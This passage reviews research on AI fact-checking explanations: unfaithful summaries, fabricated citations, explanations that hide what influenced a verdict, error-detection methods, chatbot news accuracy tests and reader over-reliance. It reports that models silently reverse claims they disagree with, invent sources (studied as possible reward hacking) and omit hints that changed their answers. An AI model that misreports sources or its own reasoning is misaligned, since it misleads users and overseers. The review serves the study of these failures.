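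The same models could also accept false evidence too readily. When Sun and colleagues gave them false evidence about claims they had judged confidently and correctly, they kept the correct verdict in only 30% to 72% of cases. Llama3-8B did badly with both false and accurate evidence. False evidence overturned 70% of its confident correct verdicts, while accurate evidence corrected only 31% of its confident wrong ones.

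Sun and colleagues scored verdicts and did not examine explanations. But a model that keeps a wrong verdict despite accurate evidence still has to explain that verdict, and nothing in the evidence supports it. The model can give a bad argument, add something from memory or misreport the evidence.

Models do sometimes misreport documents that contradict their beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reported the claim as written for 99% of the documents that agreed with its beliefs and 67% of those that contradicted them. Every model tested showed some gap, but it nearly vanished on political and moral questions, where the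 researchers expected the models to have no firm beliefs.

Some of these failures, such as refusals to summarise, were easy to see. In others, the model reversed the document's claim without saying so. These silent reversals became much more common after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On documents with harmful or socially biased claims, the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu-3 silently reversed 6% of the claims before preference training and 47% after it. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this training had penalised faithful summaries of harmful claims. Their documents were deliberately false, whereas a fact-checker hopes for reliable evidence. But evidence about a false claim often has to quote it, and a model that corrects the quotation without saying so misreports its source.

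Fine-tuning on published fact-checks could also encourage unsupported additions. The developer gives the model a claim and some documents and trains it to produce something close to the human-written explanation. But the human fact-checker may have telephoned a ministry or read an archive that is not among the documents. Training then makes the model more likely to add details that its evidence lacks, because it can learn that explanations contain such details but not how to do the research behind them.

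In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 to produce a verdict and a human-style explanation from the claim alone, so every further fact had to come from the model. They left out retrieved evidence partly because it can add noise. On one set of claims, ChatGPT's verdicts scored 44 out of 100 without evidence and 39 with it, while their fine-tuned model scored 61. The training also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. They attribute this to conflicts between the training examples and what the model had already learned, and they cite earlier work linking such conflicts to hallucination.

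ChatGPT rated the resulting explanations highly for soundness and for agreement with the correct verdict, but they had no evidence behind them, so a reader could not trace their details to a source. The experiment is consistent with the idea that published fact-checks teach a model to add facts, but it does not rule out other causes. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on the original explanations and one on versions without the unsupported details, and compare what each adds.

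### Being asked for sources

Readers want explanations to cite sources, but asking for them can lead a model to make false statements. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Zain Naboulsi, November 2026) examines whether post-training teaches models to invent citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. An answer with sources looks better than one without, and a fake source looks as good as a real one until someone checks it, so training that rewards answers for appearing to have good sources could also reward inventing them.

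Naboulsi prepared 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. They were of three kinds, with 300 of each:

- Known questions have real sources that other works cite often.
- Obscure questions have real sources that other works have cited only 2 to 49 times, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.
- Unanswerable questions ask about work that does not exist, so any source offered for it is fake.

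Three open models answered all the questions without a search tool. Each was tested in four versions, a base version and one from each of three successive stages of post-training. Each version answered under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers in total. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi looked up the citations in databases and had a language model with web search review the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one citation was fake.

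| Versions | Fabricated answers, neutral prompt | Fabricated answers, citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8 points. The effect of the request therefore depends on whether the model has had post-training, which statisticians call an interaction. Only the prompt changes within each row, so differences between models cannot explain the jump to 73.70%.

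Base models seldom cited anything, so their low figures do not show that they were careful. The base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Naboulsi later added three versions, including another base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. Adding these versions reduced the interaction to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained versions stayed almost the same, at 39.8 points.

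Longer answers have more room for fake citations, but length alone does not explain why asking for sources increases fabrication. When asked for a long answer, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers, 28.4 points less than when asked for citations. The size of that gap depends on the checking method. The method Naboulsi publicly registered before collecting any data accepted database matches as real. After a hand check found that 8 of 20 such matches were fake, Naboulsi rechecked thousands of them. Without the rechecking, the gap is 12.6 points.

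Post-training raised the fabrication rate with every prompt. On obscure questions, the combined rate for the four prompts rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the increase came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards, so rewards alone are unlikely to explain it.

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that if models invent sources because training rewards it, the increase in invented sources should be steepest on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably cannot recall it. The study did not find this pattern. With twelve versions, it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so it could have missed one. With fifteen versions, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

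Another experiment indirectly supports the reward explanation. Naboulsi trained a simple program to choose between answers by the look of their citations, including their number and whether they had the right format. It chose the final version of OLMo-2 over the base version in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that merely counted sources would therefore favour the versions that invent more of them, but the experiment does not show that the developers used such a reward.

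Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could also explain the results, because a model trained to do as users ask will give two sources when someone asks for two, even if it can recall neither. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The absolute rates are also rough, because Naboulsi alone labelled citations by hand and confirmed only about 80% of those that the reviewing model had flagged as fake.

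Scoring can distort what a fact-checking system reports about its sources, even though the system has real documents to cite and so has less need to invent them. The competition that Truong and Tian entered gave points for covering all the supplied sources. Their program set aside documents that were empty or seemed unrelated to the claim, then added a sentence to the article saying that these sources "were consulted but could not be accessed". This helped the system reach a coverage score of 0.902, compared with 0.329 for the organisers' own entry. Truong and Tian acknowledge that the sentence was there for the score. People wrote the sentence, but the incentive resembles the one that leads models to guess in tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

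### Misreporting the reasoning

An explanation can match the evidence and still misreport how the model reached its verdict. The design of some verdict-first systems makes this hard to avoid. In one that Eldifrawi and colleagues describe, a classifier reaches a verdict from text and images, and a separate language model then writes the explanation. The language model receives the verdict but no information about how the classifier reached it, so it can only construct its own case for the verdict.

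A single model that both gives the verdict and explains it might do better. Researchers have tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

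Those figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The low rates of 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. The overall rate also varied by up to 12.9 percentage points across three methods of classifying the same cases.

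Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' traces (their written-out steps) but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of what is in the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the finished fact-checking explanation would usually not learn about the hint.

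Multiple-choice questions are quite different from fact-checking, where a hint might be the name of the politician who made the claim. A model that judges texts and explains its decision is a closer comparison. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by older software, and then swapped the labels but not the summaries. They separately examined cases in which the decision stayed the same, to see whether the explanation had still shifted towards the false labels. They report substantial shifts towards the false labels in decisions and explanations taken together, and much smaller shifts when the judge had to write down its evidence before giving a score and could not change it later.

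Reading the trace does not always reveal the problem. Zahraei and colleagues examined traces from models that had changed a document's claim. GPT-4o most often planned the structure and style of its summary, then altered the claim without mentioning the change in the trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. It gave its reason in the trace, but a reader could mistake the failure for responsible caution. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not make the larger models more faithful. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it widened the gap in faithfulness between documents the model agreed with and those it disagreed with from 26 to 41 points.

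## How often do explanations contain unsupported text, and how is it measured?

In a small 2024 test, people found at least one error in 95% of the fact-checking explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote under one set of instructions. In February 2026, the best chatbots correctly answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Models improved a great deal between the two tests, but the figures also measure different things. The 2026 test scored only the answers, so it would have missed an invented detail next to a correct answer, which the 2024 test would have counted as an error.

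### Checking a statement against the evidence

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a single statement as faithful to a document if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, it is true. A statement fails if the document contradicts it or gives no way to verify it. This test catches unsupported text, but it does not catch a sourced sentence that is irrelevant or an explanation that misreports how the model reached its verdict.

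The most direct method is to have people apply the test, but this is slow and expensive, and people often disagree. Si and colleagues cite a 2025 review of two collections of labelled examples. The review found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, so even a perfect detector would have lost points.

A sentence can mix supported and unsupported material, so many researchers first split the text into single statements. Suppose an explanation of the Foxworthy verdict includes the sentence "Snopes investigated in 2013 and named Edmunds, a retired teacher, as the likely compiler." The article supports the statements about the investigation and the likely compiler but does not mention that Edmunds was a teacher. One of the three statements is unsupported, so the error rate is 33% by statement and 100% by sentence.

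Some statements also can't be checked out of context, such as "He posted it on his blog", which doesn't identify "he". Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite such statements and, separately, split longer ones, but neither step made automatic checking much more accurate. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting changed GPT-4o's score from 76.1 to 76.6 and GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 85.9. Splitting seems to help more with locating and counting errors than with recognising them.

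Several kinds of software can check explanations for unsupported text. An entailment model is a fairly small program that takes two texts and predicts whether one follows from the other. A general-purpose language model can act as a judge when given written instructions. A trained detector is a model with extra training for this task.

### Removing citations and putting them back

Many fact-checking explanations cite numbered passages of evidence. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, devised a test of those citations called citation masking and recovery. If a sentence draws on passage 9, a reader who cannot see the citation should still be able to identify that passage as the source.

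They took 100 claims from PolitiHop, the collection that includes the Foxworthy claim. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each received the claim, the verdict and a selection of evidence passages, with an instruction to cite all of them. The test then had three steps:

1. The researchers picked one passage at random and deleted its citation from the explanation.
2. Annotators read the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the altered explanation, and marked every sentence that should cite the passage.
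3. The researchers compared the marked sentences with those that had originally cited it.

Suppose sentences 2 and 4 cited the passage and an annotator marks sentences 2, 3 and 4. Precision is the share of marked sentences that had the citation, here 2/3. Recall is the share of citing sentences that the annotator found, here 2/2, or 1. The final score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

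Five people annotated each claim, but they checked only one passage per explanation. Xing and colleagues therefore also used language models, which could check every passage. The last two columns of the table come from GPT-4, the model whose annotations best matched those of the human annotators.

| Writer | Who chose the evidence | F1, people checking one passage | F1, GPT-4 checking every passage | Explanations "fully attributed" |
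|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 0.63 | 0.67 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | People | 0.52 | 0.61 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Llama 2 | People | 0.49 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 4% |

An explanation was "fully attributed" if all its citations passed. The pass mark was an F1 of 0.6, so even a fully attributed explanation could contain mistakes.

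The columns show opposite results on whether people need to choose the evidence. The human annotators recovered GPT-4's citations more easily when GPT-4 had selected the evidence, while GPT-4 as a judge recovered them more easily when people had selected it. Xing and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4's more complete check. But GPT-4 also scored the human selection higher, at 0.69 against 0.62, when it checked just one passage per explanation, so at least part of the reversal comes from changing the judge.

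The drop from 31% to 9% also occurred because GPT-4 chose about five passages per claim, while people chose about three, so there were more citations to get right. If each citation had a 69% chance of passing, independently of the others, all three would pass about 33% of the time and all five about 16%.

The choice of judge matters even more. With Mistral as the judge, 19% of the GPT-4 explanations with human-chosen evidence counted as fully attributed, compared with 66% of the same explanations with GPT-3.5. Entailment models matched human judgments much less closely than the language models did, probably because they processed each sentence in isolation. For example, one explanation of a Facebook hoax described "such posts" as part of a long-running scam, which is hard to check without the previous sentence.

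None of these figures directly measures how much text is unsupported, because a well-supported sentence with the wrong citation lowers the score, while an invented sentence with no citation may not affect it. The 31% also comes from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is an old model.

### Detectors trained for the task

Si and colleagues built FaithLens, a detector with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It reads a document and a statement, writes its reasoning and a short explanation, and labels the statement faithful or hallucinated.

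The FaithLens detector was first trained on explanations and labels that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for existing examples. The researchers discarded examples with a wrong label, examples whose explanation did not make a small Llama model more confident of the right label, and examples that added little variety, which left 28,000 of 52,000. A second training stage rewarded FaithLens for correct labels and for explanations that led an untrained Llama model to the correct label. These rewards favour convincing explanations that support the correct label, but they do not ensure that the explanations report how the detector reached its decision.

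Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 sets of examples, including summaries, dialogues and answers based on retrieved documents. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated statements, was 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 82.1 for o3 and 76.1 for GPT-4o. The gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but checking about 1,200 examples cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

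A detector that judges 86% of both supported and unsupported sentences correctly can still give a very misleading error rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 sentences, or 3%, are unsupported. The detector will flag about 26 of these, but also about 136 of the 970 supported sentences. The apparent error rate is 16%, and roughly five out of six flags are false alarms. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how often the detector errs on similar text.

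In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that also identify the type of error. Real errors are difficult to collect and label, so the researchers planted their own. A language model wrote text supported by a document, and a model then altered it in a specified way. Some alterations are crude, such as swapping names. Others are closer to the overstatements that GPT-3.5 made about Foxworthy. For example, a forecast that a company would grow becomes a statement that it grew, or "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue".

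The resulting benchmark has 519 hand-checked texts, divided among six types of error and a "no error" category. The two versions of the detector averaged 90.9% and 92.3% accuracy across the seven categories. GPT-4o was the best of the general-purpose models at 64.7%, but in that run it identified none of the errors that reversed a cause or a sequence of events. GPT-5 averaged only 49.1%, partly because it reported errors in more than half of the texts that had none.

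Much of the trained detectors' lead comes from the benchmark's similarity to their training data. When Bai and colleagues had a different model plant the errors, the detectors' accuracy fell to about 81%, though the best general-purpose model scored only 45%. Their lead almost disappeared on FRANK, a set of errors labelled by people, where the better version scored 77.2% and GPT-5 76.5% at separating texts with errors from those without. Across six other benchmarks, GPT-5 was ahead, with an average macro-F1 of 85.9 against 83.7. A detector trained to find planted errors can still miss many of the errors that models make on their own.

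### Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini

The 95% figure comes from the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 explain verdicts on PolitiHop claims. Paid annotators checked 20 explanations per method for the nine types of error. They found errors in 16 of the 20 (80%) when the researchers simply asked for an explanation, and in 19 of the 20 (95%) when the researchers asked the model to reason step by step first, a method called chain of thought. The annotators counted 25 errors in the first set and 42 in the second.

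These percentages are very rough because there were so few explanations. Four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and the difference between four and one could be due to chance. The nine types also include irrelevant evidence, so some of the explanations that failed may have contained no unsupported text.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the explanations for faithfulness, with 5 as the top score. Both methods averaged between 4.7 and 5. Under three of the four sets of instructions, GPT-4 Turbo rated the chain-of-thought explanations higher than the other method's, although people had found more errors in them.

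The researchers measured agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the annotators with Kendall's tau, which compares explanations in pairs. Tau is 1 if two judges rank every pair the same way, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. The values ranged from 0.008 to 0.15, with the highest when GPT-4 Turbo judged one sentence at a time using a list of error types. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.15 means agreement on about 57 or 58 pairs out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the near-perfect scores it gave are a reason to check any automatic judge against people before relying on it.

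Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RW-Post*, later studied explanations by systems that search for their own evidence. They collected image posts from social media that Snopes had checked. Three annotators rated 40 cases without knowing whether an explanation came from Snopes or from one of two automated systems, LEMMA and AgentFact. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini, and Xu and colleagues had built AgentFact.

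| What the annotators rated | Snopes | AgentFact | LEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Correct use of evidence | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Support for the verdict | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The paper's text describes lower scores as better, but its table marks higher scores as better, and only the table's version fits the near-perfect results for Snopes. Annotators chose among three grades, which the researchers converted to 0, 0.5 and 1 and then averaged, so the scores are not error rates. An average of 0.77 could mean that 23% of the ratings were the worst grade and the rest were the best, or that 46% were the middle grade and the rest were the best.

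Both systems used evidence better than they reasoned from it, which fits Devasier's finding that faulty logic was more common than invented facts.

One claim in the study was that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact correctly rated the claim false, but its evidence was a Getty Images search results page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign. Snopes had found the original caption, which identified the scene as a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004.

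### Answers from chatbots

Most recent figures come from tests of chatbots that answer questions about the news. The chatbot usually has to find its own evidence, so an error may come from a bad source, a bad reading of a good source, or the model's memory. The tests also differ in what they count:

- digibanglatech.news' *AI Accuracy Alarms* reports on a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 media organisations in 18 countries put the same news questions to four assistants.
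- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11 chatbots and ten false claims that were spreading online.
- Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC reports from the same day.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

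| Test | Date | Systems | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | A significant error of any kind | 45% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 | Repeating a false claim | More than 28% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | A wrong multiple-choice answer | 4.4% |
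| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Grok 4 | A wrong multiple-choice answer | 5.0% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | A wrong multiple-choice answer | 6.3% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | A factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

The EBU and BBC study comes closest to separating wrong answers from unsupported ones. The figures were 31% for missing or faulty attribution to sources, 20% for factual inaccuracies and 14% for lack of context. digibanglatech.news gives these as shares of the errors, but they are probably shares of the answers, since one answer can have several problems. One factual error was ChatGPT's statement that Pope Francis was still alive. Gemini did worst, with significant errors in 76% of its answers. In an earlier BBC test, from December 2024, journalists found problems in 51% of answers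 to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

The low rates in the February 2026 test apply only to the answers. A multiple-choice question gives a chatbot little opportunity to add an unsupported detail, and any it added would not affect the score. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of the same test by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also reports that accuracy was lower in Hindi and dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. The drop with false premises matters for fact-checking because false claims often differ from the truth in only one detail.

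NewsGuard's rates depend on how it words its prompts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that some prompts are neutral, some assume that the false claim is true, and some are designed to get around a model's safeguards. The share of responses with false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in the 2025 audit. Axios notes that in 2024 most chatbots declined to answer most questions about news and politics. Answering more of these questions could account for part of the increase, even if the models became no worse at judging claims.

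A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, produced a more favourable result in August 2026. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Results for one AI product may therefore not apply to another, even if the same company makes both.

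Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has also tested chatbots. Its August 2026 analysis found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after Full Fact had published articles about them, so the lack of a published fact-check cannot explain all of the errors. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports the total as "dozens of major errors", a count rather than a rate.

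The charity has since started a larger project. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day, some about simple facts and others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five criteria:

- Factuality covers accuracy and whether an answer represents the evidence correctly.
- Transparency covers sources, uncertainty and the separation of fact from opinion.
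- Timeliness means using current information and recognising when it may be out of date.
- Consistency means giving essentially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility covers balance and not amplifying misinformation.

In the first results, reported in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some models also attributed their statements less openly than others.

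Classifying an error requires seeing the evidence the chatbot found as well as its answer. For example, a chatbot might give an answer about voting rules that is right for England but not for Scotland. The answer overgeneralises if the chatbot found only an English source, but if it found a page that wrongly described the rule as UK-wide, the answer is false but faithful to the evidence.

Error rates are also hard to compare across models because a model can lower its rate by writing less. On Google's factuality benchmark, Gemini models tend to give more complete answers, while GPT models make fewer errors but leave more out, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

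None of these chatbot tests counts the unsupported statements in explanations that a model writes from supplied evidence. Chatbots could therefore have a low rate of wrong answers in 2026 and still include an unsupported detail in a higher share of their explanations.

### From sentences to whole explanations

A low error rate per sentence can mean a high error rate per explanation. Suppose 3% of sentences are unsupported and errors occur independently. The chance that all eight sentences of an explanation are supported is 0.97⁸, or about 78%, so about 22% of eight-sentence explanations contain at least one unsupported sentence. If errors are again independent and 45% of eight-sentence answers contain at least one, the rate per sentence is about 7%.

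Errors are probably not independent, because one mistake can cause others. A model that has written the wrong name "Fritz Foxworthy" may repeat it, and a model that starts with a wrong verdict may write the rest of the explanation to support it. Some claims also have much less evidence than others, which leaves more gaps for the model to fill.

If errors cluster, fewer explanations contain them, but each affected explanation contains more. At the extreme, 3% of explanations would contain all the unsupported sentences and no supported ones. If instead no explanation had more than one unsupported sentence, 8 × 3% = 24% of explanations would be affected. The 22% from the independent case is therefore close to the maximum.

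Of the counts here, only those of Kim and colleagues allow even a rough check of whether errors cluster in certain explanations. GPT-3.5's directly prompted explanations contained 25 errors across 20 texts. If those errors had fallen at random, between five and six texts should have had none. The annotators found four error-free texts, which is no sign of clustering, though 20 explanations are too few to rule it out.

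## Do readers notice when an explanation is wrong?

Readers often accept a wrong verdict when an explanation supports it. In one experiment, people who read ChatGPT's explanations of wrong verdicts judged only 35% of those claims correctly, a lower share than people who saw only the claims. Accepting a system's wrong output is called over-reliance, and researchers measure it by what people do, not by how they rate the system. Most of these experiments test whether readers reject a wrong verdict, and much less evidence exists on whether they notice an invented detail in the explanation of a correct one.

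### Explanations compared with source passages

The 35% figure comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023; not the FaithLens team), which tested 80 people recruited online. The study used 200 claims drawn from a collection of statements that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw two opposing explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

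On average, people judged 74% of claims correctly with an explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with an explanation, 60% less than the 2.53 minutes they took with the passages. The danger of the explanations appears only when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
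|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

Even people who had the passages did little better than chance on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and people who saw its explanations did worse. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Some wrote that an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

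Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, and most said they based their judgement on them. Yet they were right about only 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. That difference could be due to chance, because each group had 16 people and made only about 70 judgements on such claims. The drop from 49% to 35% is statistically significant. Whether readers do better with an explanation or the passages therefore depends on how often the model is right.

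Current models give fewer wrong verdicts than GPT-3.5, but a later experiment found no sign that explanations help people reject the wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

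### Arguments for and against

As one remedy, Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false, and showed readers both texts side by side without a verdict. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others because readers could no longer just adopt the model's answer. Weighted by how often GPT-3.5 was right, overall accuracy was about 69%, compared with 74% for ordinary explanations.

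GPT-3.5 could write convincing arguments for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history by number of wins. The text against the claim correctly put him fifth, while the text in favour repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. When people explained their decisions, the most common reason (42% of answers) was that one side seemed stronger. Another 27% mentioned that both texts came to the same conclusion, usually because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side. Choosing the more persuasive text is different from checking whether either is accurate, and a model that writes better than GPT-3.5 would give fewer such clues.

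Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a similar idea on people who had no means of checking the answer. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

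- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, which had solved the problem
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to defend it
- the answer with arguments for and against it

They define "false trust" as the share of the answers a person judged correct that were actually wrong.

| What people saw | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
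|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| For and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

These results do not fit the summary in the paper's introduction, where Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. By their definition, false trust was highest with the answer alone. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned participants to the five conditions at random, so knowledge should have been equally limited in all of them.

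False trust is also an awkward measure of over-reliance, because it falls if people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is more direct, and it follows from the other figures. Half of all the answers were wrong, so for the answer alone it is

57.3% × 47.3% / 50% = 54.2%

A reasoning trace did not change how often readers accepted wrong answers (54.0%), while a one-sided explanation raised the rate slightly (58.0%) and arguments for and against lowered it (46.9%). The trace did raise acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, so it carried some information, although the abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". Readers were also exactly as accurate with the trace as with arguments for and against, yet the abstract presents the latter as the only condition that helped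 people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The sample is too small to rank the conditions. Each had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The largest difference in the share of wrong answers accepted is 11 points. The main text reports no significance tests. In both experiments on two-sided explanations, readers accepted fewer wrong answers when given these explanations, but only the experiment by Si and colleagues shows this clearly.

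Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided explanations after the fact, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning. R1 produced the traces while working towards its answer, though they are not necessarily accurate records either. Readers evidently could not tell when an explanation had been made up afterwards, as Jacovi and Goldberg would have predicted.

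### Contradictions that readers catch

Readers catch some errors. When people in the experiment by Si and colleagues judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false but explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Among people who also had the passages, 63.5% of these correct judgments came from the passages and 15.9% from contradictions.

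A larger experiment supports this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025; not the Kim and colleagues behind the nine error types) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

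| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The high agreement with wrong answers shown without an explanation is mostly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answer was often the one a person would have guessed anyway. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five points. Still, explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources moved them towards the correct answer in both cases.

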